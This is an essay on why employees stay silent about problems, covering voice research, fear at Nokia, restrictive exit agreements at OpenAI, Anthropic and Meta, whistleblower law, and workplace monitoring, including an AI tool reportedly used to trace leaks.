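Whether employees are right to fear speaking up depends on what happens when they do, which researchers have only recently studied closely. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) reviews studies of the consequences for the speaker, co-workers and managers. Managers may reject the idea, and both managers and colleagues may disparage the speaker or shut them out. One reaction can also lead to another, as when a manager feels threatened and rejects a suggestion, and colleagues who see this think less of the person who made it. In other cases, a colleague admires the speaker and treats them with more respect afterwards.

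Researchers distinguish *promotive* voice, which offers an idea for doing something better, from *prohibitive* voice, which points out something harmful. Prohibitive voice is riskier for the speaker because listeners may become defensive and miss the good intention behind it. A safety warning is nearly always prohibitive, so an engineer who reports that a medical chatbot recommends lethal doses takes a greater risk than one who suggests a friendlier greeting. Results averaged across both kinds of voice probably understate the risk of giving such a warning.

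Morrison reviewed the subject again in 2023, covering a decade of research and hundreds of studies. According to a summary by Psych Safety, Morrison favours keeping the two forms of voice separate, partly because raising a problem increases the speaker's anxiety, while offering an idea increases pride. Psych Safety considers the case for separating voice from silence the review's most consequential finding, because researchers can't assume that a result about speaking up applies in reverse to staying quiet.

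Nieberle and Fladerer criticise how their field measures speaking up and managers' responses to it. Studies are often unclear about who rated the speaking up and who heard it. They also use "endorsement" for many different responses, so the word might cover both a manager who thanks an engineer for raising a concern and one who delays a launch because of it. Their review leaves out leaks and reports to regulators because it deals only with constructive suggestions made inside an organisation.

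Employees who speak up sometimes leave afterwards, although the economist Albert Hirschman treated leaving ("exit") and speaking up ("voice") as alternative responses to a failing organisation. In *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, McClean, Burris and Detert (2013) collected data from 136 restaurants at two points in time and found that the relationship between voice and departures depended on whether managers seemed able and willing to make changes. If a firm ignores its critics, complaints may therefore fall because the critics have left.

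### Nokia and the smartphone

Much of this evidence comes from restaurants and business schools, and little comes from technology firms, though that may be changing. In 2026, Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck published a study of voice, silence and the emergence of a toxic culture in a technology company. Nokia is probably still the most detailed case, although the danger there was to the business, not to anyone's safety.

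At the end of 2007, Nokia made half of the smartphones sold in the world. By late 2010 it still had no phone to match Apple's iPhone, and it later sold its phone business to Microsoft. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) examines what went wrong, using 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts conducted between November 2012 and February 2014.

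Nokia's top managers knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and they knew from internal analysis that the lack of a touch screen was the company's biggest competitive weakness. They were afraid of Apple, Google and the stock market. Middle managers were afraid of their superiors and each other. They worried much less about competitors because many believed Nokia's phones were better.

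Some of this fear came from how senior people behaved. Interviewees described a chairman who shouted at people, and an executive who struck a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Staff who had never seen this behaviour had heard about it. Nokia also reorganised often, and some people had to reapply for their own jobs. Many lived in Finland, where they could see no better employer.

The two groups' fears reinforced each other. Top managers demanded touch-screen phones quickly, and middle managers promised them even when they privately thought the schedule impossible. One manager in charge of software refused such demands and lost some of his responsibilities, while top managers turned to colleagues who said yes. When projects fell behind, people hid the delays. A supervisor told one manager to move the points on a chart to make progress look better. One unit kept quiet about its expected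 delay and waited for another unit to admit to one first.

Executives were therefore relying on progress reports that no longer reflected the state of the work. One recalled that products arrived a year or two late but were always said to be one or two months from completion. A six-month repair made little sense for a phone supposedly due the next month, so Nokia kept patching its ageing operating system, Symbian. Its N97, which was supposed to beat the iPhone, came out in 2009 and worked so badly that one top manager called it a "total fiasco". Progress reports had become the kind of proxy that Goodhart's law describes. People were under pressure to meet delivery dates, and the easiest response was to promise that they would.

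The Nokia interviews also point to futility as a reason for silence. One manager remembered colleagues openly discussing whether to tell the executives about a problem and concluding that it wouldn't make things any better. Others raised concerns but gave way when the pressure continued, and then reported good progress. A few long-serving managers who were rich or distinguished enough not to be afraid spoke bluntly, but executives dismissed their views. If managers had been less afraid, Nokia's leaders would have heard more warnings, but it isn't clear that they would have acted on them.

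Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues (2021), in *The curse of agility*, are the main critics of the fear explanation. They object to starting from a known failure and working backwards. Fear and decline may both have been present at Nokia without one causing the other, and researchers can't test whether the company would have done better under a calmer chairman. Lamberg and colleagues prefer to study Nokia's decisions, such as investing heavily in Symbian while also paying for several rival systems. They argue that a fashionable management philosophy called "strategic agility" led to constant change, internal competition and less consistent product development. The University of Jyväskylä's *Nokia ran out of time and patience* summarises their account.

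The two explanations overlap, since Vuori and Huy say that constant reorganisation also made people afraid. They don't claim that fear was the only cause of Nokia's decline, and their comparison with Apple suggests that fear alone can't have been enough. Steve Jobs also frightened his managers, but he worked closely on the iPhone and could judge a prototype for himself, which gave him a measure that their fear couldn't distort. Nokia's top team had no real software expertise and had to believe what it was told.

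The evidence that fear distorted what Nokia's executives heard is stronger than the evidence that it cost Nokia the market. People who had misled their bosses admitted it, and one top manager confirmed that being too negative put "your head on the block". But the interviews took place after the outcome was known, so memories may be unreliable, and fear is a more sympathetic reason for a false report than wanting a bigger budget. Vuori and Huy found some older evidence, including a 2007 consultant's report that described a lack of courage at Nokia. They also sent their findings to 331 former managers and asked for objections. Only 37 replied, and all but three of them agreed. Self-interest is harder to rule out. Product teams competed for resources by promising early delivery, and an ambitious manager who felt no fear might have made the same promises.

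Nokia's own records might settle some of this. Lamberg and colleagues argue that all research on the company remains tentative until scholars can use its archives, but the archives may not show what employees really felt. Interviewees told Vuori and Huy that people kept their true feelings out of email because they suspected the company of monitoring it.

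## Contracts that restrict what employees may say

Fear of their bosses was enough to keep Nokia employees quiet about a late phone. Many technology firms also use contracts to restrict what employees may say, and these can still bind people after they leave and no longer have a boss to fear. Four contract terms account for most of these restrictions, and each covers something the others miss.

Suppose the engineer who found that the medical chatbot recommends lethal doses resigns. The confidentiality agreement, probably signed on the first day of the job, bars the engineer from revealing the test results. A non-disparagement clause also bars them from criticising the chatbot based on what any customer can see, which the confidentiality agreement does not prohibit.

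A third term makes the agreement itself confidential. If a journalist notices that nobody who leaves this firm ever criticises it and asks the engineer why, the engineer cannot say "I signed something". The journalist may then mistake the silence for approval.

The fourth term concerns pay, which at technology firms often comes partly in shares or similar units that *vest*, or become the employee's property in stages over several years. Employees of a private company may be able to sell vested shares only when the company arranges a sale, so someone who left years ago can still have most of their savings in those shares. If the firm can cancel them, it can penalize a critic without having to sue and prove damages in open court.

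### OpenAI's exit agreements

Several prominent staff left OpenAI in May 2024, and outsiders speculated about the reasons because no former employee would talk, Kelsey Piper wrote in a Vox report excerpted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Piper had seen the exit agreement, which barred people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to the passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) describes that penalty as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley.

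*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post published soon after the story broke, quotes the contract, which required signatories to keep its terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who breached it was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. The post also read a clause against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships as forbidding anything that might make the company less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the clause was only meant to stop people from taking those relationships with them when they left, and a later note in the post says he may be right. His reading would still leave the ban on disparagement in place.

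Employees' original contracts required them to sign a "general release" on leaving or give up their vested units, but did not mention that the release included a lifelong ban on criticism. They learned this only after they had done the work, when they could no longer bargain by taking a different job. A separation letter gave people 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, however, the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer and make a decision involving millions of dollars.

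Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. The New York Times put the equity he stood to lose at about $1.7 million, which Kokotajlo estimated was about 85% of his family's wealth. He was still only partly free to speak, because he remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. That June, he signed the "Right to Warn" open letter. The same month, in a New York Times story quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he and other former employees accused OpenAI of racing recklessly and of using non-disparagement agreements to keep workers quiet. He kept his equity because OpenAI backed down.

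Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first Vox report. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". Vox then published leaked documents that, according to Gizmodo, suggested Altman did know. His signature was on the incorporation papers of the company that holds staff equity, and those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel units or stop people from selling them.

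The signature is weaker evidence than it looks, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have drafted. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is in a more awkward position because he had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition plainly. In a message to staff that Hasnain quotes from the Vox report, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019, said that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and took the blame for the delay. He may have signed a standard form without thinking about it. But by his own account OpenAI knew about the problem some weeks before the press did, and former staff did not hear that they were free until after the press reports.

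On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements and said it would remove the language from its exit paperwork, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release did not cover people whose clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Kwon apologised for the distress.

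Some of the release emails said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, while others released the recipient only from particular provisions. One former employee, who had worked there in 2017, wanted to announce the release but noticed that the contract still forbade disclosing that the clause had existed, and so said nothing in public until OpenAI's human resources department gave permission. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported a release. It asked anyone who was free to speak to say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative.

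Some of those 500 had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments on AI, so the agreements could have affected outside checks on OpenAI. Hilton doubted that such people felt very constrained in their official work, where they already had good reasons not to attack a company in public. He may be right about most of them, but a government that relied on their judgement would still have wanted to know about the agreement, which they were forbidden to mention.

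Since May 2024, OpenAI has said that former employees keep their vested equity whatever they say, and that its standard exit papers do not ban disparagement. Confidentiality agreements still apply, and mutual non-disparagement clauses may too.

### Why an unused threat works

OpenAI said in its defence that it never carried out the threat. That matters for the people who kept their money, but the threat could still have discouraged people from speaking out.

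Suppose a former employee holds equity worth $1.7 million and thinks there is a 10% chance that one critical remark will cost them all of it. The expected loss is 0.10 × $1,700,000, or $170,000. Few people would pay that much to criticize a former employer publicly. Even at a 1% chance, the expected loss is $17,000, and most of the benefit of the remark goes to strangers.

For many families, the expected loss understates the deterrent. A family with $2 million, 85% of it in equity, would have $300,000 left if it lost the equity. Economists often assume that people care about proportional changes in their wealth (logarithmic utility). On that assumption, the family would give up about $346,000 to avoid a 10% chance of losing the equity, roughly twice the expected loss of $170,000.

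This calculation depends on the employee's guess about the risk. OpenAI says it never cancelled any vested units, but former employees had no good way to find that out. They would have had to ask other former employees what had happened to them, and the secrecy clause discouraged such conversations.

There is some evidence that the money mattered less than it might seem. A signatory who later worked at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, replied to the canaries post that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. In their experience, confidentiality agreements limited criticism more, because most of what an insider could usefully criticise is something they saw at the company. They also mentioned informal pressure, such as a company becoming less keen to collaborate, and researchers'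 wish to look neutral. This person had sold their equity and had never realised that OpenAI might be able to take it back or block a sale, so their experience is weak evidence about someone in Kokotajlo's position. But they are probably right that deleting the non-disparagement clause leaves most of the restriction in place.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

In mid-2024 someone alleged online that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. This person relied on private information and wouldn't give details, but said they knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity. One employee who had left in 2023 said Anthropic had never offered them such an agreement. Some current staff said they weren't under one either, but this was weaker evidence, because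 OpenAI's staff hadn't seen the worst terms until they left.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that July. He said that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. The company had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had begun removing the terms in June. He said that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that Anthropic regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. It would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

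The reply therefore confirmed that the agreements existed but disputed how bad they were. A person who turns down severance loses only money the firm had offered, whereas OpenAI's leavers risked pay they had already earned. This difference matters less to outsiders, because a secret promise not to criticise misleads them in the same way however the firm obtained it. Anthropic's promise not to enforce the agreements specifically covers safety concerns, so a former employee with a different complaint would have less to rely on.

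### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have sued a critic over a clause restricting what employees may say. Meta went to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator, rather than a judge, decides the dispute.

Sarah Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta) until it fired her in August 2017. Two weeks later she signed a severance agreement that barred "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff or its products. She now says she signed under duress. According to Wynn-Williams (2026), in *Complaint*, she was recovering from a life-threatening childbirth, needed to keep her family's healthcare cover, and had to sign to be reimbursed for more than $300,000 she had spent on executives' travel and other business costs. Meta responds that when she accepted a $780,000 payout, she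 also agreed to arbitrate disputes like this one, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

In March 2025 Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Facebook of courting the Chinese government, neglecting the spread of hate speech in Myanmar and targeting advertisements at unhappy teenagers. It also accuses a senior executive of sexual harassment. Meta started arbitration four days before the book came out in the United States. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ruled after a hearing she did not attend. She says Meta had sent the notice to an email address it knew she no longer used.

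TheWrap's *Meta Moves to Block Whistleblower From Promoting Memoir Alleging Sexual Harassment* reports that Gowen found Meta likely to win its contract claim. He couldn't stop the publisher, which had signed nothing, but he barred Wynn-Williams from promoting the book or making critical comments about Meta, whether or not she believed them to be true. A non-disparagement clause is useful to a firm in large part because the accuracy of a statement doesn't decide a contract claim, whereas in a defamation suit Meta would have faced the defence that the book was accurate.

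The dispute then widened from the book to her public appearances. By her account, Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement, and in March 2026 it asked for a further $1,500 for each breach of Gowen's order. It cited events where she had discussed digital warfare and AI without mentioning Meta, because other people there had referred to the book or held up a copy. In April a second arbitrator told her she would probably breach the order by appearing anywhere she should know the book was on sale. At the Hay Festival in May, she sat on a panel and stayed silent throughout. Meta asked for more penalties, partly because it regarded the other two panellists as its critics.

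A penalty for each breach can still deter someone who has already spoken out, whereas someone who has forfeited their shares has no more equity to lose by speaking again. At $50,000 a breach, 20 critical remarks cost $1 million, and each further remark adds $50,000.

Wynn-Williams sued in federal court in California on June 25, 2026, asking it to lift the order and cancel the severance agreement. Meta called the suit an attempt to sell books and described the memoir as "divorced from reality" (Ortutay, 2026, *'Careless People' author claims Meta surveilled her for a year to enforce*). A judge heard arguments on August 20, and the second arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. The order was still in force when she gave the Orwell Lecture in London on November 26, and she had to avoid speaking directly about her own experience at Facebook, according to Political Quarterly's *The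 Modern Memory Hole*. She wrote in an essay that she rehearsed sentences in her head and often stopped before she spoke (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*).

Much of this account comes from one side of a lawsuit. Meta says that it fired her for poor performance and "toxic behavior", and that an investigation found her allegations against the executive unfounded. She argues that these statements breached the severance agreement, which also barred Meta from disparaging her. Although the clause is mutual, it favors Meta, which has a press office and far more money for lawyers.

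The arbitration failed to suppress the book. *Careless People* became a bestseller, and the attempt to silence its author may well have helped. The clause seems to have been more effective in the years before publication. Wynn-Williams says it deterred her from speaking publicly and fully about what she had seen, and she didn't file her first whistleblower report, to the securities regulator, until April 2024. If her allegations about teenagers or Myanmar are right, an account in 2017 would have been far more useful than one in 2025.

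### Terms the law refuses to enforce

American law limits these clauses in several ways, so employees are not always bound by the ones they sign. But each limit protects a particular kind of speech, and a warning about a dangerous product may not qualify.

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, prohibits impeding anyone from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. The rule expressly covers enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, and it applies to both private and listed companies. The SEC can act even if the firm never silenced anyone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that threatened witnesses in internal investigations with discipline if they discussed the matter without permission. The SEC knew of nobody who had stayed silent because of the form.

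In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC under this rule. They alleged that the company's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. If the agreements contained the alleged terms, those were arguably worse than the ban on criticism, because they would have restricted reports to the officials who investigate wrongdoing. The rule covers only reports to the SEC about securities law, so it would protect the engineer for telling the SEC that the firm lied to investors about the medical chatbot's safety, but not for telling a newspaper.

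Labour law protects some speech that securities law does not. In *McLaren Macomb*, decided in February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a Michigan hospital had broken the law merely by offering 11 furloughed workers severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The board reasoned that the terms required workers to give up their right to discuss working conditions with each other and with outsiders. A federal appeals court enforced the board's order in 2024 without deciding whether the board had been right to overturn its earlier, more lenient decisions. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew a memo that had interpreted the ruling broadly. This did not overturn the decision, which appears to stand, though a later board could reverse it.

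The ruling is also least likely to help senior staff, who tend to know most about a company's decisions, because the underlying statute doesn't protect supervisors. This probably explains why Wynn-Williams's complaint stresses that she couldn't hire people or approve budgets using her own "independent judgment", a phrase the statute uses to define a supervisor. The statute also generally protects a warning that a product endangers the public only if the warning is connected to the workers' own working conditions.

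California's Government Code section 12964.5, part of the state's Silenced No More Act, has applied since January 1, 2022. It bars employers from including terms in separation agreements that stop someone from disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace, and makes such terms unenforceable. The section covers harassment, discrimination and anything else the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. It also gives departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer, so OpenAI's seven-day deadline was close to the legal minimum.

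Wynn-Williams signed her severance agreement in 2017, before the section existed, so it is harder for her to rely on it. She points instead to Meta's 2022 statement to shareholders that it did not require staff to sign employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop them from discussing workplace conduct. She calls this statement unequivocal. But it refers to employment agreements, not severance agreements, so Meta can at least argue that it promised less than she understood.

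The word "unlawful" is the bigger difficulty for AI, because training a model that gives dangerous advice, or launching one after a week of testing, may break no law. Section 12964.5 might then not protect an engineer who says that the firm is reckless, although newer statutes on AI whistleblowers cover some of these warnings.

Ordinary contract law may help employees where the statutes don't. A contract generally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI offered departing employees only equity they had already earned. Several people who discussed the agreements in 2024 thought them largely unenforceable for reasons like this. But a former employee would have had to risk losing the equity to find out, so even an unenforceable clause could keep people quiet.

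### The case for these clauses

Firms have a reasonable case for some of these restrictions. Confidentiality agreements protect real secrets, and a company that couldn't rely on them would probably share less with its staff. That would also harm safety, since engineers can't notice hazards in work they aren't allowed to see.

Non-disparagement clauses are harder to defend, but they have some justification. A firm may dismiss someone for good reasons and expect that person to complain loudly that the dismissal was unfair. It may be unable to respond without revealing private details about the person or their colleagues. So it offers money in exchange for a promise not to criticize it, and the employee can decide whether the right to complain is worth more. If courts refused to enforce these agreements, firms would presumably pay less severance. Meta can also argue that Wynn-Williams was a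 senior executive who took a large sum, and that it was only enforcing the agreement she had signed.

This is a good argument for a narrow clause. A firm that wants to avoid a public row over a dismissal can ask the employee not to discuss it, and still let them disclose the agreement. It doesn't need a lifelong ban on criticising its products, let alone a secret one. The argument also holds only if nobody besides the firm and the employee has anything at stake. When the engineer sells a promise not to discuss the medical chatbot, the patients who use it bear the risk but have no say in the deal.

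## Workplace monitoring and leak investigations

A confidentiality agreement mainly deters people who think the firm could find out they broke it. If the engineer who found the lethal doses emails the test results to a reporter, the firm can't enforce the agreement until it knows who sent them. Firms therefore record much of what staff do at work, and they investigate when an internal document appears in the press.

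### What a firm can see

An employer that runs its own email and chat systems can usually read what staff write there, including direct messages. Shared documents keep a history of who opened, edited or downloaded them. Software on a work laptop can record the websites someone visits, the files they copy to a memory stick and, if the firm wants, every keystroke. Badge readers log who entered which building and when. American law mostly allows this monitoring on company systems, particularly if the firm has told staff about it.

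The records reveal more at companies where more of the work happens in writing. *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, by Palazzolo, reports that former employees of OpenAI, then a company of about 3,000 people, said everyone there constantly used the messaging app Slack to discuss their work. A search of OpenAI's Slack would cover many conversations that colleagues elsewhere have in person.

A firm sees much less of what happens on a personal phone. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, hides messages from everyone except the participants, but a participant can still show them to someone else. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired the researchers in October 2026 over chats with an outside expert, and that they deny wrongdoing.

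### How investigators trace a leak

Investigators start with the published text and look for internal files that contain the same phrases, figures or mistakes. An outdated launch date, for example, can identify the draft the reporter saw. Access records then show who opened it.

Suppose a news story quotes a memo that 400 people have opened. The story also gives a launch date that appears only in an early draft, which 30 people opened, and repeats a remark from a chat channel with 60 members. Perhaps six people are in all three groups. They are the obvious suspects only if the reporter had a single source. If one person passed on the date and another passed on the remark, all six may be innocent.

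The American government used this method in 2017 to find Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), after a classified report reached a news site. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report and only Winner had been in email contact with the site from a work computer. The emails were about a podcast transcript, not the leak. Winner later pleaded guilty, but the same evidence would have pointed to her even if one of the other five had leaked the report.

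A firm can also prepare for a leak by giving each recipient a slightly different copy. If a memo has 12 gaps between sentences, and each gap can be one space or two, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible versions, enough to give each of 3,000 employees a different one. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker this way. The method fails if the reporter paraphrases the memo instead of printing it.

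### The ChatGPT version that looks for leakers

In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI uses a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of leaks. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team enters the text into this tool, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The tool suggests files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. A summary of the original report, Palazzolo's *to catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, describes the process as checking news articles against access logs.

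The account comes from one unnamed person, and nobody is publicly known to have lost a job because of the tool. The Decoder suggests that the tool may be based on an internal AI agent that OpenAI engineers had recently described, which uses Slack messages and Google Docs to answer employees' questions. This is plausible, but it is a guess.

A leak-tracing tool that has never caught anyone can still deter people, just as OpenAI's power to cancel equity did without being used. It also makes investigations faster. A security team that needs a week to trace each story will probably pursue only the most damaging leaks, whereas a team that needs ten minutes can investigate every leak, including one about a skipped safety test.

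Easy tracing also lets a firm compare the lists of people who opened each leaked document, which could cast suspicion on the wrong people. Suppose a company of 3,000 has had five leaks, and a typical employee had opened one in five of the leaked documents. If those choices are independent, an innocent employee has a 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, chance of being on all five lists, so roughly one person will be on them all by coincidence. Now suppose that 20 of the staff work on safety and read four in five of the documents, because their job is to look for hazards across projects. Each has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of being on all five lists, so about six or seven of them will be. A careful investigator would allow for how much each person normally reads, but safety staff who know about the comparison still have a reason to read less.

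### Leak dismissals at Meta

In January 2025, Meta's security chief, Guy Rosen, warned staff in a memo that the company would take "appropriate action, including termination" against leakers. Fortune (2025) reported that someone promptly shared the memo with The Verge. By February 27, Meta had publicly confirmed firing about 20 people for sharing confidential information outside the company and said it expected to fire more, according to *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information* (Shibu, 2025).

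Meta explained that it tells employees when they join, and reminds them periodically, that leaking is against its policies "no matter the intent", as quoted in eNCA's *Meta fires employees for leaks amid Zuckerberg's Trump pivot*. A rule that ignores intent is easy to administer, but it treats an employee who warns the public about a danger the same way as one who passes on gossip about a meeting.

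Meta did not disclose what the 20 dismissed employees had leaked or to whom, Quartz reported, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of leaker they were. The leaks that preceded the dismissals concerned unannounced products and internal meetings, according to heise online's *Due to leaks to the media*, so there is little reason to think that Meta was mainly pursuing people who had warned about safety.

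Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that the company was making progress on catching leakers. He also argued that a leak makes the company less likely to change what the leaker objects to, heise online reported. This may often be true, since managers don't want to reward leaking. But the public protests at Google in 2018 changed decisions, and an employee who has seen colleagues raise a problem internally without result may not be persuaded.

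### Filters, keystrokes and badges

Companies also monitor staff for reasons unrelated to leaks. In May 2025 Microsoft employees noticed that emails containing "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" or "genocide" arrived hours late or not at all. Some of them had been protesting against the company's contracts with the Israeli military. Frank Shaw, a spokesman, confirmed that Microsoft had acted to reduce political emails, which people had been sending to tens of thousands of colleagues who hadn't opted in. He said there was an established forum for such discussions.

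A company may reasonably object to mass emails, but the filter appears to have screened for words rather than the number of recipients. The Intercept (2025) reported that the filter held up all emails that mentioned Palestine, not only those sent to large groups. Deliberate misspellings got through, as did "Palestinian". The banned words were a poor proxy for mass political email because a determined campaigner could easily avoid them, while an engineer with a work question about a customer in Gaza might not know to do so.

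The engineer's question could have mattered. Microsoft said that month it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but admitted it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In September, after the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, the company cut off some of the unit's services.

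Meta's most intrusive monitoring was meant to train AI. In April 2026 it began installing software on US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots. Meta said its models needed real examples of how people use computers, and it would not use the data in performance reviews. When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied that work laptops had no opt-out. The software could also record people using Gmail, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

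More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against Meta's employee tracking programme. In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. An engineer then discovered that staff across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations, according to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026). Meta paused the programme that month (Washenko, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, 2026), and it was still suspended in September. Meta says participation would be optional if the programme returned.

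Nothing suggests that Meta used these recordings to look for leakers. But an employee deciding whether to write to a lawyer has to consider what the software could capture, because the company's stated purpose for it might change. The episode also provides a security argument against monitoring, because Meta created a large new store of confidential information and then failed to protect it.

Other companies have given more ordinary explanations:

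- **xAI.** In July 2025 Musk's AI company told the "tutors" who train its Grok chatbot to install Hubstaff, a tracking tool, on their personal laptops if they had no company machine. At least one person reportedly resigned, according to People Matters. Screen monitoring was compulsory, The American Bazaar reported. xAI presented the tool as a way to streamline work and see what tutors did each day.
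- **Google.** In October 2019 some employees accused the company of building a browser extension to detect organising, because it reacted to calendar events with more than 100 guests. Google said that the extension only showed a reminder, to reduce calendar spam.
- **Amazon.** In 2023 the company began giving managers individual badge records for office staff. It said that these would help them discuss attendance, which it had started to require three days a week.

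### Does being watched change what people do?

Some of the best evidence on how monitoring affects behavior comes from government surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that revealed how widely the agency monitored phone records and internet use. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney studied whether people then became less willing to read Wikipedia articles about terrorism, even though reading them is legal.

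Penney took 48 articles on subjects such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", chosen from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles received over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney compared average monthly views before and after June 2013 and also fitted this equation to the 32 monthly totals:

views = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × intervention + β₃ × postslope + error

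Here β₁ is the trend before the revelations, β₂ is any sudden jump or fall when they appeared, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. This separates a shock from a decline that was already under way.

Citizen Lab's summary, also called *Chilling Effects* (2016), reports that traffic fell by nearly 30%, and by more for topics that survey respondents considered especially private. The larger fall for private topics is useful evidence, because a general loss of interest in terrorism wouldn't obviously produce it. It doesn't rule out other causes, though. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could have raised traffic just before the revelations and made the later fall look larger.

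Other studies found smaller or shorter-lived effects. Penney describes one by Marthews and Tucker that found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, and one by Preibusch in which changes in behaviour "faded quickly". An experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert on embarrassing online disclosures found little chilling effect. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid the 48 topics if they knew the government was watching. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), so most people probably don't expect surveillance to change what they read.

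Penney studied encyclopedia readers who had just learned that a government might be watching them, whereas engineers at an AI company have usually known since their first day that the firm logs what they open. The study's focus on reading is the part most likely to carry over, because access logs also record reading. An engineer who avoids an incident report because opening it might look suspicious later never learns about the hazard. A survey about speaking up wouldn't detect this effect, because the engineer has nothing to withhold.

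In a more direct test of speech, Stoycheff (2016, *Under Surveillance*) showed 255 people a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State. A randomly chosen group was also reminded that the government could monitor what they did online. Participants then said how willing they would be to respond and what they thought most other people believed. Among those who had seen the reminder, people who thought they were in the minority were generally less willing to speak. The effect was clearest in people who considered the surveillance justified.

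That last result is worrying for AI companies, where safety-minded staff often support strict security. Monitoring might make these staff the most reluctant to question a popular launch. But the participants only said what they would do about a stranger's post. An engineer who has found a lethal fault has a much stronger reason to speak, but could also lose their job for doing so.

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) describes an experiment in a huge mobile-phone factory in China. Researchers who worked on the production lines found that workers had invented faster methods but hid them whenever a manager came by, because hiding a method was easier than explaining it. The managers saw what they expected to see. Bernstein then had curtains put up around some of the lines, and output on those lines rose by roughly 10% to 15%.

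Bernstein could tell that work behind the curtain had improved because the factory counted the phones it made. A research laboratory has no such count of hazards noticed or good objections made. Laboratory staff still seem likely to hide things from observers, as the factory workers did, since Nokia's staff kept their true feelings out of email for the same reason. A firm that reads its chat channels to learn what staff think may therefore get a less accurate picture the more closely staff believe it is reading.

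Monitoring doesn't always have large effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) pooled 94 samples with 23,461 participants. Monitoring had almost no relationship with performance (a correlation of −.01) and a small one with stress (.11), accounting for about 1% of the variation in stress. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was open and less invasive. The meta-analysis covers monitoring of how well people work, so it doesn't show how a search for leakers affects warnings from staff. Its findings suggest that a firm could reduce some of the harm by telling staff plainly what it monitors and why.

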